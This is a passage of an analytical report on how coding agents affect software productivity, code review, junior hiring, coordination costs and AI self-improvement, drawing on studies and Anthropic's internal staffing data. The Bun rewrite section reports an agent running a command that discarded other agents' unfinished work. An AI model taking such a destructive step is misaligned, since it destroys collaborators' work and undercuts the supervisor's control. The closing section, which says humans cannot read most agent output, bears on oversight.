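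One possible cause is that agents write worse code than people do. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, favours this explanation because the average pull request didn't grow. Firms may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and had time to look about once a week.

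How long the bottleneck lasts depends on its cause. If agents write poor code, better agents will fix the problem. If firms don't trust the code, they may relax their rules as its record improves. If reviewers simply have too much to read, firms need more reviewers or AI that can review code. In March 2026, about 80 percent of the firms used some form of AI review, but it covered only 10.8 percent of pull requests.

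Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November with data to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) found that the update still supported the view that AI writes code faster than developers can read it.

### Amdahl's law and pass-through

Even without slower reviews, 30 percent more code would not have meant 30 percent more software, because coding is only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. If p is the share of the time spent on coding and s is the factor by which coding gets faster, then

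overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them coding. Even if coding became instant, the other 70 hours would remain, so faster coding alone can make the work at most 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast.

Agents at Chen and Stratton's firms were far from instant. If they made coding 1.3 times as fast, the 30 hours of coding would fall to about 23 and the whole job to 93, a gain of about 7 percent. The study couldn't rule out a gain of up to 12 percent, so the firms may have gained what Amdahl's law predicts without the study detecting it.

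Slower review would reduce even this gain. If review took 10 of the original 100 hours and that time rose by 49 percent, the saving would shrink from about seven hours to two. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the 49 percent includes time that code spent waiting in a queue.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people can spend the hours they save on the remaining steps. At the junior engineer's firm they couldn't, because only the senior engineer could approve changes. A team with five coders and one fully occupied reviewer finishes no more work when the coders get faster. The company can do the same work with fewer coders or turn some of them into reviewers, but until it does, more changes wait for review.

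Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding speed that shows up as more finished work. In Chen and Stratton's data, code rose by 30 percent and finished work by at most 12 percent, so pass-through was at most 40 percent.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger gains in coding among individual developers, but again, little of the gain carried through to releases. The study compared GitHub developers who used AI with similar developers who didn't, following more than 100,000 people through three generations of tools. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by 140 percent once developers also had agents that worked alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that worked alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Pipeline Mag reports that in a later version with over 500,000 developers, the gain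 in commits grew to 240 percent and the gain in releases was still 30 percent.

If coding takes 30 percent of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law predicts 24 percent more finished work, which is close to what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. The time developers spend on other things is enough to explain the gap between commits and releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also reports a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, so more code can do little to make up for missing human work.

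The size of the gap also depends on how coding is measured. For agents that work alongside a developer, IT Brew reports a rise of 741 percent in lines of code, 65 percent in pull requests and 20 percent in releases. Lines of code are the worst of these measures, since they rose in METR's first trial even though the developers got slower. Calculating the pass-through from lines of code will therefore underestimate it.

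Finished work is hard to measure too. Chen and Stratton counted tasks and projects that firms had marked as complete in Jira, a program for planning and tracking work. If engineers now put more into each task, the count wouldn't show it. To check, they trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change. This check would detect a shift to bigger tasks, but perhaps not the same task done more thoroughly. A team that plans ten tasks every two weeks may also keep planning ten out of habit, even if it could finish twelve.

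Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and that many companies keep AI away from their most important features. Both would lower the count of new features, but the saved time would still have some value.

If pass-through is as low at AI companies, each of their projects still needs nearly as much human labour as before. But AI research may pass on more of the gain than ordinary software development does. A program for one experiment may run once and never reach a customer, so it needs less formal approval. A bug in it can still ruin the result, though.

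Amdahl's limit on the overall speedup also rises steeply as agents take over other steps. With 70 percent of the work still at human speed, research can go at most 1.43 times as fast. The limit would rise to 10 times if agents also did the testing, reviewing and routine analysis, leaving only 10 percent of the work at human speed. So firms' experience up to early 2026 is a poor guide to how much faster research could go once agents do more than write code.

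### Fewer hires, no extra departures

Raymond and Dillon made a cleaner comparison between companies by using the dates when their GitHub contracts came up for review. All 5,414 companies already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. Large companies find it much easier to buy a new tool at such a review than to make a separate purchase, which needs its own legal and security checks. GitHub had set the review dates before it began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023, so the dates have little to do with how fast a company was about to grow.

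A year after their review dates, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. Most companies would have made the same decision about Copilot without a review, so the effect on those that bought it because of the review must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these companies cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people to 39. The number of people leaving didn't change.

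Two checks support the result. Contract reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other nontechnical professionals. If the reviews had merely coincided with annual budget cuts, hiring should have fallen in at least one of these cases.

Technical headcount didn't change measurably in the first year. But the average company had about 1,040 technical workers, and 16 fewer hires a quarter is 64 fewer a year. If hiring stayed that low and people kept leaving at the same rate, the technical workforce would end each year about 6 percent smaller than it otherwise would. Chen and Stratton could not have detected a fall of that size among engineers, so the two studies don't conflict.

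Nearly all of the fall was in junior jobs that consist mostly of coding. Companies that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers but about as many experienced ones as before. They became choosier about experienced engineers, and those they hired had 1.3 more years of potential experience on average and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.

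Junior developers gained the most speed in the workplace trials of Copilot. Evidently, a tool can make junior staff more productive and still reduce the number a company wants. Companies often give junior engineers small, well-specified pieces of code to write, and an experienced engineer with Copilot can now write these without delegating.

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when Copilot in these companies mostly suggested code and answered questions. Coding agents can do far more of a junior engineer's work. They may also lead companies to want more software, and the study can't show which effect will be larger.

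### Young workers in national data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for the same pattern across the American economy. It used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as in Raymond and Dillon's companies, and older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment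 at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the 19 percent gap isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed. Part of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which could have many causes. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it leaves out start-ups, which may be hiring the young people that older firms aren't.

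Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, found weaker signs of the same thing in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Their measure of exposure combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for. Young workers' rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than before ChatGPT. The result was barely statistically significant, so the true fall could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

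The entry rate counts people starting jobs, while the ADP figures count people who have them, so one can't check the 19 percent against the 14. Both figures still point in the same direction. A research review published by Brookings, an American think tank, still described it as premature to say AI had harmed particular groups of workers.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

The job market for young programmers would have weakened after 2022 even without AI. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. Technical hiring also fell at companies that never bought Copilot, where the monthly hiring rate for all staff dropped from 2.7 percent to 1.8 percent of the workforce by the end of 2024.

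The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Software companies often pay engineers for years before a product earns anything, so higher rates hurt them more than most companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers remained after they adjusted for each occupation's exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

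Companies had also hired heavily in 2021, and a company with too many engineers can go for years without needing new ones. This fits the early part of the decline well. But by November 2022, exposed occupations were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This supports the view that AI affects young workers in general, but it doesn't settle whether AI affects young programmers, whose employers over-hired the most.

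A change in American tax law also affected the same employers. Until 2022, a company could deduct its developers' salaries from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth in the first. A start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' salaries made no profit but now owed 21 percent corporate tax on $900,000, or $189,000. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States.

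The tax change gave companies a good reason to hire fewer developers, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would turn away only the youngest. The gap in the ADP data also grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year after Congress reversed the tax change. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found that hiring of young workers fell similarly in jobs exposed to AI in Britain, where the American rule didn't apply to most employers.

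The age pattern is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks, because any hiring freeze hurts 23-year-olds more than 45-year-olds, most of whom already have jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Higher interest rates wouldn't produce that pattern. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, though, so some of it could reflect a general slump in jobs for graduates.

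Raymond and Dillon's comparison is the best evidence that AI caused part of the decline. Companies with an early contract review faced the same interest rates and tax law as companies with a late one, but hired fewer junior engineers. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider slump. They also caution that the people these companies turned away may have found work elsewhere, so the national effect could be smaller than the effect on companies that adopted Copilot. It could also be larger, if those companies took business from competitors that then cut staff.

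### How employment can grow while entry-level hiring falls

Openings for new graduates can halve at a company whose engineering workforce is still growing. For example, a company with 1,000 engineers might lose 100 a year and hire 150, 90 of them juniors, for a net gain of 50. If it hired only 45 juniors and the same 60 experienced engineers, it would still gain 5.

Young workers are also a small part of most occupations. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, 8,000 of them aged 22 to 25, total employment would rise by 4.6 percent if the young group shrank by 11 percent and the rest grew by 6 percent. So the record number of American software developers in early 2026 doesn't rule out a bad job market for graduates.

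Some of the growth among older workers is a delayed effect of earlier hiring. A developer who started at 24 in 2021 was 29 in 2026 and had moved into an older age group without changing jobs. The 22-to-25 group loses about a quarter of its members to aging each year, and only new hires replace them, so a fall in hiring appears in that group's numbers long before it appears in the total.

A company that hires few entry-level engineers can avoid a shortage of experienced ones as long as it can recruit them from other companies, but the industry as a whole can't. The number of engineers grows only if more people enter the occupation, from university, other jobs or abroad, than leave it. If entry-level hiring stayed low for ten years, experienced engineers would become scarcer and employment would eventually stop growing, unless agents had also reduced the need for them.

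AI companies would probably feel such a shortage late, because they are small compared with the software industry and pay very well. Anthropic has also shifted its technical hiring away from juniors, but it can recruit engineers whom other companies trained before 2022. Research judgement may be harder to find this way, because few people outside the AI companies have run experiments on the largest models.

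## Growing complexity and the cost of coordination

Faster coding can also create work. As a program grows, somebody has to understand, repair and connect more parts, and a company that hires more people to help must also coordinate them. If this extra work grew fast enough, it could cancel the gain from coding agents.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the program before they can contribute, and the people who teach them get less of their own work done.

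Suppose ten programmers have ten person-months of work left, so they will finish in one month. Their manager adds five people, who for the first month produce nothing and each take up half of an experienced programmer's time. The team does only 7.5 person-months of work that month and finishes about five days late. If 30 person-months had been left, the same five newcomers would have cut the time from three months to two and a half. Brooks's law therefore applies to projects close to their deadline, and a growing company can avoid the delay by hiring early.

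Communication is a more lasting cost. In a team of n people, each person could need to talk to n − 1 others, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of 10 has 45 possible links between pairs of people and a team of 100 has 4,950, which is 110 times as many links for ten times as many people.

Real organisations avoid most of these links by dividing the work. If 100 people are split into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders coordinate across teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 between leaders, or 495 in all. But this only works if the teams' tasks are fairly independent. Tasks may be hard to separate when everyone is trying to improve the same AI model, because a change to the training data can alter the effect of a change to the training method.

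Brooks also recommended "surgical teams", which *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes as a few specialists who make most of the changes while others support them. A researcher who directs several agents works similarly. If agents let five people do the work of ten, the number of possible links between people falls from 45 to 10. Less need for coordination could then add to the gain from faster coding, if the company uses agents to shrink its teams.

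### Does output per person fall as teams grow?

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann (1861–1931) found that individuals tend to become less productive as their group grows (*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, 2016). Two research teams at ETH Zurich looked for this effect in open-source software and came to opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, divided the history of 164 projects into five-day windows and compared the number of people active in each window with the number of changes they made. On average, output grew as the number of people to the power 4/3. Doubling the number of people therefore multiplied output by about 2.5 and raised output per person by about 26 percent, though the effect was weaker in large groups.

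Two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues measured how much text developers changed each week in 58 projects, each with more than 50 contributors. Output per person fell as teams grew. They linked the decline to coordination, which they estimated from how often people had to edit code someone else had written. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes the reasoning behind this measure.

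Both groups later suggested that they had disagreed because they chose different projects. Most of Sornette and colleagues' projects had fewer than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to both sets of projects. The table shows how many projects had rising output per person.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
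| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues apparently left out periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed many of the weakest results. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, and this makes very small teams look extremely productive. The corrected figures include the periods missing from the first method and exclude the first 330 days of each project from the second.

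Even after these corrections, output per person rises in 85 percent of the projects by one method and 37 percent by the other. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how each group defined a team. Sornette and colleagues counted only people active in the same five days, and an approaching release can bring in more people and make each of them busier. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days, so their teams included people who had done one small job and left.

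Sornette and colleagues also suggest that average output rises with group size because a few people write a very large share of the code, and a bigger group is more likely to include one of them. This would happen even if working together made nobody faster.

Gut and Goldman cite a later study that found slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20 people and losses in larger ones. Another study, limited to small projects, found higher productivity where a few people did most of the work. None of these researchers could assign people to teams at random, and volunteers can leave a project whenever they like, so the results may not carry over to a company. If they do, an AI company has a reason to keep its teams small, but it could still employ more people by running more teams.

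### Lehman's laws and Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

In the 1970s the computer scientists Meir Lehman and László Belady studied how OS/360 changed from one release to the next. Lehman's conclusions became known as the laws of software evolution. Under the law of continuing change, a program people use in the real world must keep changing or become less and less useful. Under the law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Lehman later added that such programs must also keep growing to satisfy their users.

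These are generalisations from case studies, and people can slow the growth of complexity by spending time on clean-up. Programmers call clean-up that they have put off "technical debt".

Faster coding might not help for long. Suppose a team has 400 working hours a week, and every thousand lines of code need half an hour of upkeep a week. Once the program reaches 800,000 lines, upkeep takes all 400 hours and nobody has time to add anything. If agents speed up writing but not upkeep, the team only reaches this limit sooner. To free up time for new work, it needs more people, faster upkeep or less code.

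At an AI company, technical debt matters most in the system that trains its main models, because researchers can discard code written for a single experiment.

In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulty, such as working out what a payroll system must do when tax rules conflict, comes from the problem itself. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing the solution in code. He predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. High-level languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and removing what remained could bring a tenfold gain only if it still took up at least nine-tenths of programmers' time.

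An agent that only turned instructions into code would face the same limit, but today's agents also do some of the essential work. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing training jobs to one obscure setting, the hard part was understanding the system, and the fix was probably short. Brooks's argument still holds for the essential work agents can't do, but it gives no reason to think that this share will stay fixed.

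### Cursor and Copilot in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI-written code makes later work harder. The study followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, the code editor most developers chose in METR's first trial. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It then used a difference-in-differences design, as Chen and Stratton did with firms, to compare these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

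In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and developers made 55 percent more commits. After two months, both gains had disappeared. There were longer-lasting increases in warnings from a program that scans for likely faults, which rose 30 percent, and in a score for how hard the code is to understand, which rose 42 percent.

Most of the extra complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, they found that Cursor raised complexity by only about 9 percent. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would have gained most of the same complexity.

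It's also doubtful that complexity ended the speedup. Projects slowed as their code became more complex, but according to the study's model, complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor. The researchers think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Some of the gain in speed remained in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person losing interest could change a project's results considerably.

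The study is good evidence that faster coding leaves more code to maintain, but weak evidence that maintenance uses up all the time saved. It also warns that companies that require reviews and testing may catch problems that volunteers miss.

Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied coordination more directly. They combined public records from 2021 and 2022 with GitHub's private data on which projects used Copilot. In projects that used it, code contributions rose by 5.9 percent, because 3.4 percent more people contributed and each person contributed 2.1 percent more. But contributions took 8 percent longer to integrate. More people joined the discussion of each change, and each person said more.

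The extra output outweighed the delay, so projects still merged more code on time than before. The delay grew most for occasional contributors, who know a project less well and need approval from its core developers to add code. Copilot therefore helped occasional contributors write code but gave core developers more to discuss.

Copilot was then mostly an autocomplete tool, so the 8 percent delay is weak evidence about agents that can write a whole feature. Code reviews slowed much more when the firms in Chen and Stratton's study adopted agents.

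### The argument that friction will slow self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses frictions like these to argue against runaway AI progress, since recursive self-improvement can only keep accelerating if the process doesn't lose efficiency. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he accepts that models already help build their successors. But he expects the losses to grow as companies add more agents, making progress closer to linear than explosive.

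One reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers get many separate ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the later stage of a model's training, is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

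Another reason is coordination. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same solutions. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day. People also have to decide who gets the company's scarce computing power, and that decision remains political even with better agents.

Duplication reduces the benefit of extra agents. Suppose each agent picks one of 20 equally promising ideas at random. Ten agents will try about 8 different ideas between them. Forty agents will try about 17, so four times as many agents cover only about twice as many ideas. If somebody assigned the ideas instead, 20 agents could try all of them, so coordination can be worth the effort it takes.

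Six months later, Lambert was somewhat more optimistic about speed. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) concedes that thousands of agents could bring a big short-term acceleration and expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future. The remaining bottleneck would be people's understanding, including the intuition that produces new hypotheses.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite. Its authors, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think rapid automation could overcome the frictions that could slow AI research, such as duplicated effort and hard-to-automate tasks. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, so a far larger workforce of AI systems could speed it up a great deal.

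In the example with 20 ideas, a tenfold cut in the number of agents has a larger effect than a tenfold increase. Cutting the number from 40 to 4 would reduce the ideas they try from about 17 to about 4, while raising it from 40 to 400 would add fewer than three. Better agents might also think of new ideas, which would weaken this objection. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mixed and partly indirect, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

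So far, friction doesn't seem to have cancelled the gains. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI assistance, but notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. A doubling is also compatible with Lambert's expectation of large early gains that later level off.

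Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how friction could determine whether the acceleration sustains itself. The model has three main quantities. The first, a, measures how strongly an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The second, χ (chi), is the share of this gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The third, σ, measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution that economists write with the same letter. An improvement leads to ever larger improvements if

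χ × a ÷ σ > 1

Suppose a is 1.6 and σ is 1. If half of the gain survives, the result is 0.8, and the effect of each improvement fades over successive generations of AI. If better reviewing raises the share to three-quarters, the result is 1.2, and the effect grows. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI company. But when the result is close to 1, a moderate change in friction could determine whether the effect fades or grows.

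Burtsev notes that human review can become a bottleneck as the workload grows, which would lower χ just as agents became more productive. A company could still keep χ high with people in the loop if they evaluate and integrate the agents' work efficiently.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) acknowledges that self-reinforcing growth usually runs into limits and flattens into an S-shaped curve, but adds that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research. Lambert could therefore be right that friction will eventually limit growth, but wrong about how much AI improves before then.

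### Rewriting Bun

Agents can also reduce complexity and coordinate with one another. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a good example of both. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Bun's developers had written most of it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks one at a time. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

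Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a year to rewrite the program by hand and would have to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime. In May 2026 he had Claude agents do it instead. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for the other agents. The agents tried the rules on three files, then began on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were interfering with each other's work. One agent set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another restored some, and then an agent ran a command that discards changes. Sumner banned such commands and later divided the work among 64 agents in four copies of the code.

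A team of 64 has 2,016 pairs of members who might need to communicate, but these agents hardly needed to because they all followed the same written rules and mostly worked on different files. New agents could start work after reading the rules, without taking weeks of an experienced colleague's time. Communication and training, two of the reasons behind Brooks's law, therefore slowed the work much less than they would in a human team.

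At least two other agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that Rust's checks had missed, such as code that would have freed the same memory twice. When a problem kept coming back, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code in July and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

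The rewrite shows that agents managed by one person can make a very large change to a complex program, and that they can do maintenance people had put off because it cost too much. In the example of the team with 800,000 lines, cheaper upkeep would let the team manage more code.

But Bun was unusually well suited to this because people had already made most of the hard decisions over several years. The agents had a working original to copy and a set of tests with a million checks, which could run on either version because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner also kept the program's structure the same so the agents didn't have to redesign it, and the team planned to tidy up the new code later.

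Some work at an AI company resembles the Bun rewrite. If agents rewrite a training program to run faster, engineers can check whether it still gives the same results as the old one. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model learns better when it starts with easy problems has no original to compare with. Agents can test whether the experiment's code runs correctly, but not whether the experiment answers the question. The Bun rewrite is therefore much stronger evidence about engineering than about research judgement.

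### What friction does to staffing

Extra review and integration work changes the mix of people a company needs. Suppose a team has eight people who write code and two who review it. Agents then double the writers' output, and each change takes 8 percent more labour to review. If the company keeps all eight writers, it needs about 4.3 reviewers, and the team grows from 10 people to 12.3. If it wants no more code than before, it needs four writers and about 2.2 reviewers, and the team shrinks to 6.2. Reviewers make up 35 percent of the team in both cases, up from 20 percent.

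More reviewers don't always mean more jobs, because friction also makes each project more expensive, and the company may respond by doing fewer projects. Suppose people still do all the work and agents would have doubled productivity at the 100-person laboratory, but friction cuts the gain to a factor of 1.5. If demand elasticity is 0.5, the laboratory shrinks to 82 people instead of 71, so friction saves 11 jobs. If elasticity is 1.5, it grows to 122 instead of 141, so friction prevents 19 new jobs.

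People who already know a system well, like the core developers in the projects Song and colleagues studied, are most likely to benefit from friction. A company short of such people can't quickly fix the shortage by hiring, because new hires take time to learn the system, which is one of the reasons behind Brooks's law.

But the demand for reviewers may not last. Agents reviewed every line of the new version of Bun, while Sumner supervised the process and looked for problems in the output. If agents could review research as reliably, a company would need people mainly to supervise, and one person might supervise a lot of work.

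## Hiring and headcount at AI companies

The most direct evidence on how much work one person can supervise comes from Anthropic's studies of its own staff. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Wilmers and colleagues used staff records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' score sheets for job candidates in their October 2026 study. They also talked to 17 employees. An earlier study, Anthropic (2025), relied more on what people said about their own work, using 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers and researchers.

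### More engineers, but a smaller share of juniors

Anthropic tripled in size in the year before the study. It hired more technical staff than before, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew even faster, so the technical share of the company fell from 61 to 56 percent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes these figures from the study, along with those on junior staff, which attracted the most attention. Since early 2025, the junior share had fallen from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff.

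These shares are easy to mistake for numbers of people. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people while its shares change as Anthropic's did.

| Group | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 | 1.8 times |
| Experienced technical staff | 482 | 1,445 | 3.0 times |
| Nontechnical staff | 390 | 1,320 | 3.4 times |

The number of junior technical employees rises by about 80 percent in this example. The example matches Anthropic only roughly, because the junior shares cover a slightly longer period than the tripling. Anthropic may still have been hiring fewer juniors each month by the end of the period. Their share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so total technical hiring had to triple just to keep the number of junior hires the same, and the study reports only that it grew. Promotions also lower the junior share of staff,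 because promoted engineers stay at the company but no longer count as junior.

The timing suggests that AI was a cause. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that the teams that used Claude most began to question the need for juniors in January 2026, when they found they could leave more coding and debugging to it. By April, engineering and research teams were giving junior posts lower priority. By June, juniors made up only 6 percent of technical job postings, though they still made up about a quarter of hires in nontechnical departments. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, adds that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work.

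Anthropic also became much richer and better known over the same months. It could probably hire experienced engineers who would have turned it down in 2024, which may have made it less interested in training new ones. That would explain some of the decline even if agents had no effect, but not why the decline sped up so suddenly after a new model came out.

In an April survey, about a third of managers of machine learning teams and a fifth of managers of software teams said they were hiring less because of AI. A team can still grow when its manager hires fewer people than planned, although Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, describes these managers as "reducing headcount". If a third of the machine learning managers each hired a quarter fewer people than they otherwise would have, and the rest changed nothing, hiring for those teams would be about 8 percent lower. That drop would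 not be noticeable in the total headcount of a company that was tripling in size.

Anthropic gives its employees shares, tracks which jobs are at risk, and tries to move people into new roles before their current ones disappear. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of this helps the junior workers the company never hires.

### What hiring managers look for

Wilmers and colleagues studied changes in hiring criteria by using an automatic classifier on the score sheets of thousands of people hired since 2024. Mentions of a candidate's skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to 15 percent for technical jobs and from 7 to 28 percent for nontechnical ones, according to 华尔街见闻. For technical candidates, comments on autonomy and judgement grew most, while knowledge of a particular field made up less of the assessment. One manager told the researchers that models would probably stay good at some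 things and bad at others, so the team needed people who could move between fields.

Part of this shift may come from hiring fewer juniors. Interviewers have more to say about the judgement of someone who has run projects for ten years than about a new graduate's, so the score sheets would mention judgement more often even if nobody's standards had changed. Comparing candidates at the same level would separate this effect from a change in standards.

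Hochstein thinks Anthropic probably still tries to infer judgement from the usual coding and system design questions in its interviews, rather than testing for it directly. If so, the company may want judgement more than before without being much better at finding it.

Meanwhile, people outside the technical departments have started to write software. Zhou reports that nontechnical employees used Claude for coding about twice a month each in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. In three or four hours, a salesperson built a dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days. Like the physicists who learned FORTRAN, these people do some of programmers' work but aren't counted as technical staff.

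### Human attention as the bottleneck

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time, counting agents that ran entirely on their own. By August, counting only the sessions that employees directed themselves, agents worked 6 hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 in the research departments.

These ratios depend heavily on how the study counts hours. Park explains that Wilmers and colleagues assumed a 40-hour week for employees and added up the time of every agent, including those started by other agents. A ratio of 19 to 1 therefore means 760 agent hours a week for each person in research, the equivalent of about four or five agents running day and night. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same bad idea, that counts as ten hours. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but apparently includes shorter ones, so some of the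 hours may be idle time.

The growth is more informative than the level. If Anthropic counted both months the same way, there were at least six times as many hours of directed agent work per hour of employee time in August as in March. Over those five months, Anthropic seems to have cut the human time behind each hour of agent work far faster than it added people. Nobody has measured whether an improvement to a model now takes less human judgement.

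Agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting for people. This suggests that the company badly needs more staff, but that share also depends on how many agents each person starts.

Suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. Someone with three agents is always busy and completes 20 of these rounds an hour, and each agent is paused a third of the time. With ten agents, the same person still completes 20 rounds an hour, but each agent is paused 80 percent of the time. If clearer instructions halved the attention needed, the person could complete 40 rounds an hour with those ten agents, which would help the company as much as hiring a second person.

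People can't read everything the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into reading time at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the weekly reading time per person in each department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Since a week has only 168 hours, engineers and researchers must be accepting work they haven't read in full and relying on tests, summaries or other agents to find mistakes. Reading every word would take more than ten full-time people for each engineer or researcher the company has.

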